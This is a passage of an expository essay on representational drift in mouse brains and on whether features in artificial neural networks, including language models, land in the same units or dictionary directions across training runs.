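Even if someone identified the neurons in that patch that respond to one letter, the list might be out of date within weeks. Neuroscientists have found what they call representational drift in several parts of the brain: different neurons gradually come to respond to a familiar thing while the animal's behaviour stays the same. If the neurons that represent an item can change without harm, the brain presumably does not depend on those particular neurons, and something else about the code must stay constant or keep adjusting.

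### Following the same cells for weeks

To detect drift, experimenters must be sure they are recording the same neurons each time. With electrodes, they recognise a neuron by the shape of its electrical pulse. *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues, 2020) followed 379 piriform neurons in six mice for 32 days, using a thin probe cemented to each mouse's skull so that the probe could not move. A neuron's pulse on the last day had a median correlation of 0.97 with its pulse on the first, while pulses from different neurons on the same day correlated at 0.31.

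Every eight days, the mice smelled a set of four or eight odours. Only 2.8% of the neurons kept stable responses throughout. The strength of a neuron's response to an odour on one day explained 52% of the variation in its response eight days later and 8% after 32 days. A classifier that used neural responses from the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff identified 74% of odours correctly on the day it was trained and 33% at the end (guessing would give 25%). The share of neurons responding to each odour hardly changed, so the cortex had not simply become less responsive.

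In another group of mice, the experimenters paired one odour with a shock. The mice kept avoiding that odour, but the neural responses to it drifted about as fast as the responses to neutral odours. Daily exposure did slow the drift. Schoonover and colleagues measured the angle between an odour's population responses on different days, where 90 degrees means they are unrelated. The angle grew by 0.4 degrees a day for odours the mice smelled daily and by 0.9 degrees for unfamiliar ones. When daily exposure stopped, the difference disappeared.

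Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, used calcium imaging to follow neurons in five mice for about a month. They matched cells across days by their position and surroundings, and checked every match by eye. The mice ran through a virtual maze and turned left or right depending on the colour of the walls at the start. On a given day, about 29% of the active neurons carried information about which kind of trial it was. Of the neurons identified on at least 15 days, only about 2% were informative every time. Inhibiting the parietal cortex reduced the mice's accuracy from about 85% to just above chance, so they still needed it for the task.

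Drift is different in the hippocampus, where cells gain and lose place fields but the fields rarely move. Ziv, Burns and colleagues (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, imaged four mice on a familiar track in ten sessions over 45 days. About 31% of all the cells they found were active in any one session, and about 20% of those had place fields. If each session's place cells were a random draw from all the cells, about 6% of one session's place cells would have fields again in another. The real figure was about 25% for sessions five days apart and 15% for those 30 days apart. When a cell regained a place field, the field was nearly always in its old location.

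A hippocampal cell can therefore drop out of the code and later return representing the same thing, so chance seems to have more effect on whether the cell takes part than on what it represents. In the parietal cortex, by contrast, the probability that an informative neuron would still be informative later approached the level expected if the cells had swapped identities at random.

The relation between two place codes can also stay the same while the codes change. In *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory*, Rubin, Geva and colleagues imaged mice in two familiar environments. The code for each environment changed over days, but the remapping between the two codes remained stable.

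Many other neural codes change less. Neurons in the primary visual, touch and auditory areas largely keep their tuning to basic features, such as a position on the skin or a pitch. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports relatively stable odour responses over months in the bulb, which is only one step before the piriform cortex, where responses drift. In 2022 Kristopher Jensen, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues found that neurons in the motor cortex and striatum of rats kept the same relation to movement for weeks.

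### How much of the drift is real

Errors in matching cells make a code look less stable than it is, because mistaking one cell for another looks like a change in tuning. *Simultaneous two-color imaging with a dual-channel miniscope in freely behaving mice* notes that the microscope's view may also shift slightly between days, so a cell near the edge drops out of the recording without having changed. Peden-Asarch, Honan and colleagues (2026), in *Stars2Cells*, say that existing matching methods perform worse over repeated sessions.

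The method used to align images can change how the drift appears to progress. *A comprehensive suite for extracting neuron signals across multiple sessions* introduces a new alignment method and applies it to the dentate gyrus. With this method, the population's activity changed at a steady rate, but with two older methods the drift followed an exponential curve.

Matching errors are unlikely to explain the main findings, though. In the piriform cortex, responses to familiar and unfamiliar odours drifted at different rates in the same neurons during the same sessions, and mismatched neurons would have affected both. In the hippocampus, wrong matches would have scattered the returning place fields along the track.

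Changes in behaviour are harder to rule out. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (Yuan, Serences and Aoi, 2026) reports eye tracking from 14 adults who looked at the same photographs in six sessions over two to four weeks. Where people looked differed more between sessions that were further apart. When the researchers dimmed the parts of each photograph that a person had looked at less and passed the result through an artificial vision network with fixed connections, the network's responses also drifted.

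This could help explain why drift in the visual cortex is more common with films and photographs than with simple stripes, which give the eyes less to explore. But dimming parts of a picture is a crude substitute for moving the eyes, and the experiment did not measure how much of the drift in real neurons comes from changes in gaze. It also provides little evidence about drift in responses to smell.

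It is also uncertain where the piriform drift comes from. The bulb's stability suggests that the drift arises in the piriform cortex or its inputs. However, new inhibitory cells join the bulb throughout a rodent's life, and *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* uses a simulated circuit to explore whether they contribute to the drift. A reviewer objected that the projections from the bulb to the piriform cortex are more structured than the model allowed for.

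### Reading a code that rotates

Drift would be harmless to a downstream area that could still read the code. To see what this requires, suppose a population has two neurons, with responses measured as changes from the resting rate so that they can be negative. Over 30 days, every pair of responses (*x*, *y*) rotates by about 37 degrees, to (0.8*x* − 0.6*y*, 0.6*x* + 0.8*y*). A downstream neuron subtracts the second response from the first and treats a positive result as a sign of citrus fruit.

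| Smell | Response on day 1 | Response on day 30 | Old readout, day 1 | Old readout, day 30 | Adjusted readout, day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | (5, 0) | (4, 3) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Lime | (4, 3) | (1.4, 4.8) | 1 | −3.4 | 1 |
| Smoke | (0, 5) | (−3, 4) | −5 | −7 | −5 |

The rotation doesn't change the distances between the three responses, so the representational geometry stays the same. But the old readout now misclassifies lime as something other than citrus fruit, and lemon evokes the response that lime used to evoke. Changing the readout's weights from 1 and −1 to 1.4 and −0.2 restores the original answers. Stable geometry therefore makes it possible to correct a readout, but a fixed readout can still fail.

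Redundancy can keep a fixed readout working. Suppose the readout sums the activity of many neurons that each carry the same weak signal and independent noise. If 80% of them lose their tuning but stay noisy, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to a fifth, and the readout would need 25 times as many neurons to compensate. The readout does better if neurons fall silent or lose their preference than if they acquire the opposite one. In the parietal cortex, fewer than 5% of neurons switched to preferring the other kind of trial, and Driscoll and colleagues found that a fixed readout stayed above chance for more than a week.

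Ziv and colleagues could estimate a mouse's position to within about 13 centimetres using a decoder trained 30 days earlier, but they gave it only the cells that had place fields on both days. A downstream neuron could not select those cells in advance, so the test shows that the information was still there but doesn't show that the brain could use it without adjusting.

A readout also stays accurate if responses change only in directions that do not affect it. The readout in the example takes the difference between two neurons' responses, so adding 2 to both has no effect. A readout that extracts ten quantities from 1,000 neurons is unaffected by changes in at least 990 independent directions. However, random drift would not stay within those directions, so something would have to confine it. Schoonover and colleagues found no sign of this in the piriform cortex. Training the classifier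 on several earlier days should have helped it find any combination of neurons that stayed informative, but its accuracy did not improve. Still, they recorded about 60 of roughly a million neurons in each mouse, so they could have missed a small stable group.

The remaining possibility is that the readout keeps adjusting. With drift of about one degree a day, each adjustment would be tiny, but the readout needs a signal to set its direction. In 2022 Michael Rule and Timothy O'Leary showed in simulations that a redundant code and Hebbian plasticity could let a downstream population follow slow drift without outside correction. This explanation fits the piriform results best if mice store an odour's meaning in the piriform cortex. They may store it elsewhere, since the stable signals from the bulb also reach other regions.

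### Does drift preserve the geometry?

In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) tracked more than 110,000 neurons in six mice that walked around a figure-of-eight maze over 47 days. The population's response to a given position changed steadily, at about the same rate in four cortical regions. When one region changed more than usual between two sessions, the others usually did too. They interpret this as coordinated drift, but acknowledge that variations in recording quality or in the state of the whole cortex could produce the same pattern.

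The geometry changed far less. For each session, the group computed how similar the responses were for every pair of 36 positions, and these similarities had an average correlation of 0.957 between sessions. They then found the rotation, with reflections allowed, that best mapped one session's responses onto another's. Applying it raised the correlation between the two sets of responses from 0.334 to 0.979.

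The second result adds little to the first, because a rotation can always map one set of responses onto another with the same geometry if there are enough neurons. The methods also don't describe any test on positions left out of the fit, and the best rotation reached a correlation of 0.497 even with the positions in random order.

Shuffling the positions is also a weak control, because it destroys the pattern in which nearby positions usually evoke similar responses and distant ones do not. A population whose place fields were all redrawn at random for each session would still show this pattern, as long as the fields were smooth and numerous. Stable geometry is therefore compatible with an entirely random choice of neurons.

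The similarities between neural responses to different stimuli also don't always stay constant. Schoonover and colleagues found that the similarities between responses to different odours changed from day to day, and gradually approached what they would be if the odour labels were shuffled. They had deliberately chosen odours that were unlike one another, whereas earlier work had found consistent geometry across mice for chemically related odours. Drift may preserve strong similarities, which come from shared inputs, and lose weak ones.

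### Aligning one brain with another

Rotations can also be used to compare individuals, whose neurons have no natural one-to-one correspondence. Let *X* be a table of one brain's responses, with a row for each item, and *Y* the table for another brain and the same items. After reducing both to the same number of columns, the experimenter finds the rotation *R* that minimises

‖*XR* − *Y*‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the tables. They then apply *R* to items that played no part in the fit. If the rotated responses still match, the two brains share some geometry.

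In 2023 Mostafa Safaie, Juan Gallego and colleagues compared neural activity during movement among monkeys reaching for targets and among mice pulling a joystick. They reduced each animal's activity to a few dimensions and aligned how it unfolded over time. The aligned activity was similar across animals of the same species, and a decoder trained on one animal could predict another's movements. The alignment method could stretch dimensions as well as rotate them, which makes a good fit easier to get. Some similarity was also expected because the animals moved in similar ways, but the monkeys' activity matched while they were preparing to move too.

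Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, used a stricter test. They analysed brain scans of people who had each looked at about 10,000 photographs, fitted the rotations to some of the photographs and measured agreement on others. For the *k*th dimension, the agreement between persons *X* and *Y* is

*r*ₖ = Σₖ(*X*,*Y*) / √(Σₖ(*X*,*X*) Σₖ(*Y*,*Y*))

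where Σₖ(*X*,*Y*) is the variation the two people share and the other terms are each person's own reliable variation. If each person has a variation of 4 and they share 2, the agreement is 0.5.

Within each person, the photographs evoked reliable variation across several thousand dimensions. The variation in the *k*th dimension fell roughly as *k*^(−1.6), so the tenth had about a fortieth as much as the first. People shared many of these dimensions, but the comparison between people covers fewer of them because it could use only photographs that everyone had seen. The researchers could detect the weaker dimensions only by averaging over many at once, so they could not say what any one of them represents.

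Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, argues that researchers who report very different numbers of dimensions, such as thousands in vision and a handful in movement, are often asking different questions. For example, the activity of grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, spreads over about six dimensions in a standard linear analysis, but it lies on a doughnut-shaped surface where two coordinates specify any point.

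Alignment cannot show whether two brains use corresponding neurons, however good the fit. Renumbering the neurons in one brain is a kind of rotation (or reflection), so the alignment would undo it. The fit would be equally good whether a shared developmental plan or chance had assigned the neurons. Aligning brain scans can't address the question at all, because scans don't resolve single neurons.

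### Face cells that change their tuning in a fraction of a second

Drift takes weeks, but neurons in the face regions of monkeys change what they signal during a single response. Shi, Bi and colleagues recorded from two of these regions while showing three macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects (*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, 2026). They described each picture by 60 features taken from an artificial vision network, and modelled a neuron's response as a weighted sum of those features. The weights define the neuron's preferred direction, along which its response grows fastest. They fitted the weights separately for faces and for other objects, in 20-millisecond windows.

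Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, a typical cell had similar preferred directions for faces and for objects, and responded more strongly the more face-like the picture was. Then its preferred direction for faces reversed along the two main features. Suppose a cell's response is at first 10 + *f*₁ + *f*₂ and later 10 − *f*₁ − *f*₂. A very typical face with features (3, 2) evokes 15 and then 5, while a less typical one with features (1, 1) evokes 12 and then 8. The cell therefore responds more strongly to the more typical face at first, and to the less typical one later.

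In one region 62% of the cells clearly reversed, as did 57% in the other. The change took less than 20 milliseconds and happened at about the same time across the population. The cells also became tuned to finer facial features, which made it easier to reconstruct the particular face from their activity. Their preferred directions for other objects stayed the same. In the artificial network, the same analysis found that units' directions for faces and objects agreed, so the difference in the monkeys' cells was not a by-product of the method.

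This switch happens in the same way each time a face appears, and the cells remain face cells throughout, so it is not drift. One could still give each cell a fixed assignment, but it would have to specify how the cell's tuning depends on the kind of picture and the time since the picture appeared. Averaging over the whole response would blend the two codes, and calcium imaging, which produced the salt-and-pepper maps of rodent cortex, is too slow to separate them.

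## Which units carry a feature in an artificial network

A monkey's face cell stays in place while its tuning changes, so an experimenter can find it again. Units in an artificial network have no such location. They are typically arranged in layers, and each unit multiplies the signals from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. Training begins with random weights and adjusts them step by step. Researchers can record every unit and retrain the network from new random weights, so they can test directly whether a feature ends up in the same unit again.

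### Swapping units

Suppose one unit in a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) responds to stripes and another responds to curves. If the two units swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same sum with its terms in a different order. A layer's *n* units can therefore be ordered in *n*! ways, or *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1, without changing the function the network computes. Three units have 6 orderings, ten have more than 3.6 million, and 96 have about 10^150.

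The units are also interchangeable before training, because their initial weights come from the same random distribution. Each is therefore equally likely to become the stripe unit. This symmetry guarantees that the numbering of a layer's units has no meaningful order. There is no such guarantee for the piriform cortex, where a shuffle test found no order by odour but a better test might still find some.

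"Random" here refers to differences between training runs. If a run is repeated with the same initial weights and the same examples in the same order, the same unit will become the stripe unit, unless rounding errors change the outcome. The symmetry applies only within a layer, since units in different layers receive different inputs. In networks that scan an image with a set of filters, it applies to the filters but not to positions in the image.

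### Rotating the axes

A layer's activity is a point in a space with one axis per unit. Reordering the units only relabels the axes, while a rotation turns each axis into a mixture of the old ones. If a network were purely linear, rotating a layer's activity and building the reverse rotation into the next layer's weights would leave the output unchanged. A single unit would then be no more meaningful than any other direction in the space.

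Most networks are not linear. Many use a function called ReLU, which replaces each negative number with zero. If two units have activity (0, 5), ReLU leaves it unchanged. But if we first apply the rotation from the drift example, which turns (*x*, *y*) into (0.8*x* − 0.6*y*, 0.6*x* + 0.8*y*), the activity becomes (−3, 4). ReLU turns that into (0, 4), and rotating back gives (2.4, 3.2) rather than (0, 5). So the rotation changes what the network computes, whereas swapping the two units would not.

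An axis is privileged if the network or its training treats it differently from other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that privileged axes make features more likely to line up with single units but do not guarantee it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes a way to test whether a trained network's activity clusters around the privileged axes, avoids them or is unrelated to them.

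Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain both kinds of space. Their feedforward layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit, which makes single units privileged there. There is much less reason to expect privileged axes in the residual stream, a running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. Each layer reads the stream through a table of weights, and those weights could compensate for most of the effect of a rotation. One remaining reason is that Adam, a popular algorithm for updating the weights, scales the update for each weight separately, so a rotation would change how the network learns. In 2023 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported evidence that Adam causes a few coordinates of the residual stream to take unusually large values.

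### Storing more features than there are units

A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a picture contains a clock. Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from ResNet50, an image classifier. One unit responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Polysemantic units resemble cortical neurons with mixed selectivity, though their combinations of features are often stranger.

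The same paper attributes polysemantic units, which respond to more than one thing, to the free choice of axes, since a feature that lies along one axis becomes a mixture of several after a rotation. But ResNet50 uses ReLU, so the choice of axes is not entirely free. Polysemantic units may instead come from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activity, and these directions are not quite perpendicular.

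Superposition works because high-dimensional spaces have room for many nearly perpendicular directions. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for identical ones. For two random directions in *d* dimensions, its typical size is 1/√*d*. In 4,096 dimensions, this is 1/64, or about 0.016, so two random directions are typically within about one degree of perpendicular. A set of 100,000 such directions contains about five billion pairs, and on average fewer than one pair would have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

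A later layer can read a feature by measuring how far the activity extends along that feature's direction. A feature present at strength 1 gives a signal of 1. Every other active feature adds a small error. These errors are as often negative as positive, so they partly cancel, and *k* other active features produce a total error of about √*k*/64. With 20 other features active, the error is about 0.07, which is small compared with the signal. With 1,000 active, it is about 0.5, and the reading becomes unreliable. A network can therefore store a great many features, but only if few of them are active at once.

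Trained networks seem to spread features across units less evenly than random directions would. If the directions were random, every feature would be spread thinly over all 4,096 units, and no single unit would carry it. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes an analysis in which the most important features get their own dimensions, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important may be left out. It also cites experiments in which the early layers of language models held many features in superposition, while the middle layers included units dedicated to high-level features.

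### How the initial weights can decide which features share a unit

Features can also share a unit even when the network has enough units for each feature to have its own. In 2023 Victor Lecomte and colleagues analysed simplified networks of this kind. Training encouraged sparse activity, which tends to concentrate each feature in one unit, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight for it. Sometimes the same unit started with the largest weight for two features, so both could end up in it.

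Features often land on the same unit by chance. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and with 1,000 units each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a unit, so about five pairs will collide even though there are ten times as many units as features. Reducing the expected number of collisions to 0.5 would take about 10,000 units. Some collisions resolve during training, but a constant fraction remains.

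Initial weights act much like excitability in the amygdala, since a small difference that exists before learning biases which unit is recruited. However, an excitable neuron has an advantage for any memory, while a large initial weight gives a unit an advantage for only one feature. Someone who knew the initial weights might predict which unit would carry stripes and which would carry curves. But a new random draw would change both predictions, so over many runs the assignment is arbitrary with respect to content.

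Finding polysemantic units, even many of them, does not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that proving it requires showing that the features' directions are not perpendicular and that the features can still be read out. If researchers can recover more features than there are units, the network must be storing more features than it could with perpendicular directions.

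### Do separate runs produce the same units?

Because the numbering of units is meaningless, researchers compare networks by pairing units that respond similarly. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random initial weights. Each classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of test images correctly. They then correlated the activity of every unit in one network with that of every unit in the same layer of another.

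Some units had counterparts with correlations close to 1, while the worst-matched units had a best correlation of only about 0.3. Agreement was highest in the first layer, whose 96 units respond to simple patterns such as edges. Groups of units also seemed to agree better than single units. For instance, one network might use six units to represent variation among faces and another five, which leaves at least one of the six without a partner even though both networks represent the same variation.

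A unit's best correlation can be high by chance when there are thousands of candidates. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) therefore compared it with a baseline. They trained five versions of GPT-2, an early language model, from different initial weights and recorded their hidden units on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each unit, they found the best correlation with any unit in another version. For the baseline, they mixed that other version's units with a random matrix, which acts roughly as a rotation, and found the unit's best correlation with any of the mixtures. The unit's excess correlation is its best correlation minus the baseline, averaged over the other four versions.

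The group called a unit universal if its excess was above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 units qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in a small model from another family. The universal units were usually silent and occasionally very active, and most had a clear interpretation. Some responded to tokens beginning with a particular letter, and others to medical text or to a comma in the previous position. Their best partners tended to be at a similar depth in the other network, so a unit's layer, unlike its number within the layer, is informative.

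The 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and it strongly affects the result. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied three thresholds to the small GPT-2 at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through training.

| Training steps | Universal if excess is above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
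| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the agreement was already present at the first of these points, and more than 80% of the universal units were still universal at the next. Units therefore seem to take on shared roles fairly early. But even with the most lenient threshold, nearly nine in ten units had no close counterpart in another run.

Nandan and colleagues also report that silencing the universal units changed the models' predictions considerably, while silencing all the others changed them very little. It would be surprising if about 94% of the hidden units contributed almost nothing, since most of the models' capacity would then go unused. Silencing equal numbers of universal and other units with similar activity would better test whether the universal ones matter more.

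### Do the units' own axes matter?

Another test of whether single units are meaningful is whether two systems agree better along their own axes than along random ones. The experimenter pairs the units of the two systems by their responses, then rotates one system's axes at random and pairs them again. Rotation preserves the distances between responses, so any loss of agreement must come from the change of axes. Khosla, Kanwisher and colleagues, who found preferred axes in human and monkey cortex, also ran this test on artificial networks for vision and hearing. The networks' own axes again agreed across systems better than randomly rotated ones, according to *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026).

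The same paper extends the test to language models. The models' own axes carried information that a comparison of distances alone would miss, but some other rotation always gave better agreement. Part of that gap is inevitable, because a rotation chosen to maximise agreement will nearly always beat the original axes. Still, the result suggests that features only partly line up with units.

This is compatible with the small number of universal units in GPT-2. The rotation test averages over a population, so a minority of well-matched units, or a slight tendency among all of them, is enough to pass it. Axes can also be better than random ones without being unique, so the result does not conflict with *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), which is sometimes cited as evidence against it. That paper concludes that networks trained from different initial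 weights do not converge to a unique set of axes.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes shared axes to the demands of the task. Its main example is that early layers of image networks develop units tuned to edges, like neurons in V1, even when the training objective depends only on the network's final output. If a hard task has few good solutions, separate systems are more likely to find similar ones. This could explain why the match is good for edges and poor for most units in a language model, although it is hard to tell in advance how many solutions a task has.

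### Finding features with a learned dictionary

If features lie along directions that cross many units, pairing units will miss most of the agreement between networks. Researchers therefore look for the directions themselves, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activity *x* of the first as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

where *b* is a constant, each *d*ᵢ is a direction in a learned dictionary, and *z*ᵢ is how strongly that direction is active. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and keeps most of the *z*ᵢ at zero, either by penalising activity or by keeping only the *k* largest values, a method called TopK. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the original layer has units.

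A sparse autoencoder also starts from random weights, so researchers can train it twice on the same network and compare the results. They calculate the cosine between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other, match each direction with at most one partner, and count the pairs with a cosine of at least about 0.7, meaning an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions have a typical cosine of only 0.018, so pairs this close are very unlikely to arise by chance.

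In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features matched between dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model. They saw the same problem in three language models and with several kinds of autoencoder, and TopK was less stable than an older design. Two later studies report much better agreement between smaller dictionaries. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained a very small dictionary five times on a reasoning model's activity, averaged over each sentence. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compared pairs of dictionaries of three sizes trained on Gemini embeddings, which are lists of 3,072 numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

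| Study | Entries in the dictionary | Share matched between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | 15 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | About 131,000 | 30% |

The three studies used different models, so the decline down the whole table could have several causes. The rows from Peng and colleagues are more comparable with each other, but they include only a single repeat at each size, and the largest dictionary could use 64 entries per text while the others could use 32.

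Although the percentage of entries that match falls as the dictionaries grow, the number of matches rises. The dictionaries with 512 entries had 470 in common, those with 4,096 had 3,564, and those with 32,768 had 17,856. A larger dictionary therefore finds many more reproducible features, but the number of entries without a match grows even faster, from 42 to 532 to 14,912.

Peng and colleagues explain this by supposing that the model has a fixed set of elementary features. In their theory, a dictionary too small to hold them all recovers the most common ones first. Two runs should then find the same features when those features appear in many texts, but different rare ones, because many rare features are about equally useful for filling the remaining entries. Consistent with this, common features were more likely than rare ones to reappear in larger dictionaries.

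However, agreement between runs does not show that a feature is elementary. Of the directions in the 512-entry dictionary, 91.8% had a match in another run, but only 59.2% had one in every larger dictionary. Some of the rest may be mixtures that are reliably useful in small dictionaries. One entry in the 4,096-entry dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films and toys, which had separate entries in the largest dictionary. An unsupervised dictionary also cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, however many times someone retrains it.

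### Is the dictionary unstable, or the network?

Each of these experiments kept the network fixed and changed only the dictionary. The 30% agreement shows that this method does not find a unique list of features in one network, but it is not direct evidence about whether two networks would learn different features.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up a network's activity but not a complete list of what the network uses. Peng and colleagues think such a list may exist and that each dictionary finds part of it. Both views are consistent with the finding that dictionaries agree less as they get larger, but they differ on features that appear in only one of two dictionaries. Such a feature should reappear in a sufficiently large dictionary if it is elementary, but there is no reason to expect this if it was one arbitrary way of dividing the activity.

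The evidence so far gives some support to Peng and colleagues. About 70% of the directions in their 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 entries. When they trained dictionaries on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. But only 48.5% of the directions in the 32,768-entry Gemini dictionary persisted in both larger ones. They studied embeddings, which summarise a whole text, so the result may not apply to the activity inside a model that is generating text.

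Comparing two networks is harder because their spaces have different axes. A direction in one has no obvious counterpart in the other, so researchers have to match dictionary entries by when they are active. Any disagreement may come from the networks or from the dictionaries. Suppose two networks had exactly the same features, and each dictionary found a random half of them. Only about half of the entries would match. The agreement between two dictionaries of the same network is therefore a rough ceiling for the agreement between dictionaries of different networks.

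Peng and colleagues compared their largest Gemini dictionary with an equally large one for Nemotron, an embedding model from Nvidia. About 11,000 entries, or 8%, had a counterpart whose activity correlated with theirs at 0.7 or more, and about 27,000, or 21%, had one at 0.5 or more. These shares are low, but it is unclear how much of the mismatch is due to the models, because there was no second run at this size to show how well two dictionaries for the same model would match. The number of matches is still large for models from different companies. The shared features included trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and trigonometric half-angle identities.

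### Do networks converge on the same representation?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Phillip Isola and colleagues proposed a much broader kind of agreement, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between image and text models, because they are all learning about the same world. The hypothesis is about representational geometry, so it could be true even if no two networks shared a single unit.

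Much depends on how researchers measure similarity. One method, neighbour overlap, takes each item, lists the items closest to it in each network and counts how many appear on both lists. With 1,000 items and lists of ten, unrelated networks would share about 1%. Another method, centred kernel alignment, compares the whole pattern of similarities. If *X* and *Y* are two networks' tables of responses, with a row for each item and the average of each column removed, it is

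CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two geometries are identical apart from their overall scale.

This measure can be high for networks that have nothing in common. For two tables of independent random numbers, each with *n* items and *d* units, the expected value is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,000 items, this is about 0.09 for 100 units and 0.8 for 4,000. Real activity varies along fewer dimensions than random numbers, so the inflation is usually smaller, but width alone can still make networks seem more alike. Deeper networks can also seem more alike if researchers report the best match between any two layers, because there are more pairs to choose from.

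*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Fabian Gröger and colleagues, corrects for this with a shuffle test that reorders the items in one network and leaves the numbers of units and layers unchanged. According to the summary in *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), neighbour overlap still grew with model size after the correction, but most of the growth in centred kernel alignment disappeared. As models get larger, their representations seem to become more similar in which items are close to one another, but there is little evidence that they become more similar in overall geometry.

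*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes this as a sign that some of the reported convergence was spurious correlation. That is fair for the global measure, but the growth in neighbour overlap remained after the same correction. A high score that is not due to chance can also be misleading. *Representation biases* (2025) warns that two systems can appear closely aligned when they agree on only some of their features, because simple features often account for much more of the activity than complex ones.

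In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects to find out what the models' representations have in common. For each model, they measured how similar its responses were to the two photographs in every pair, and broke this pattern of similarities down into 50 dimensions. A dimension might group photographs of food, for example, or of things with a similar texture. They then paired the dimensions of every two models and scored each dimension by how well it matched its partners, correcting for chance by shuffling the photographs.

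The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model agreed at a median of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions reached only about 64% of the level the method allows. People who looked at the photographs could make sense of nearly all the widely shared dimensions, which mostly reflected kinds of object, but could find no pattern in 78% of the least shared ones.

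Mahner and colleagues also scored untrained networks, random noise and raw pixels, and all of them scored near the bottom of the scale. The shared dimensions therefore come from training, not from the photographs or the design of the networks alone. Among the trained models, the average score had no reliable relation to size or image classification accuracy. This doesn't fit well with the idea that models converge as they become more capable, at least within vision. However, the study measured a different kind of agreement from neighbour overlap, and most of the models are small by current standards.

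Dimensions specific to one model accounted for as much of its similarity pattern as the shared ones did, so they are not just noise. The analysis cannot show which units carry a shared dimension. It is based on the distances between responses, and rotating the responses does not change those distances, so the same dimension could lie along a single unit in one model and be spread over hundreds in another.

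## Large-scale organisation in artificial networks

Retraining a network usually moves its features to different units, and the numbering of units within a layer has no meaning. Artificial networks can still have some order above the level of single units, but "large scale" cannot mean distance between units. The term can refer to depth, since layers come in a fixed order, or to branches and experts, which are groups of units that the designer has partly separated from the rest. It can also refer to groups of features that are often active together or have similar directions.

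In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare the emerging theory of artificial neural networks to statistical mechanics, which describes summary quantities instead of the motion of every particle. If the comparison is right, larger groups of units should be more predictable than single units.

### Branches and experts

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was too large for one graphics processor, so its designers divided its early layers into two branches, ran each on its own processor, and let them exchange signals only after the second layer. One branch developed mostly detectors for black-and-white edges, and the other mostly detectors for colour. The designers reported that this happened in every run, although the branches sometimes swapped roles. The two branches had the same design and differed only in their random initial weights,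 so they were interchangeable, just as units within a layer are. One could therefore predict that colour and edges would separate, but not which branch would detect colour.

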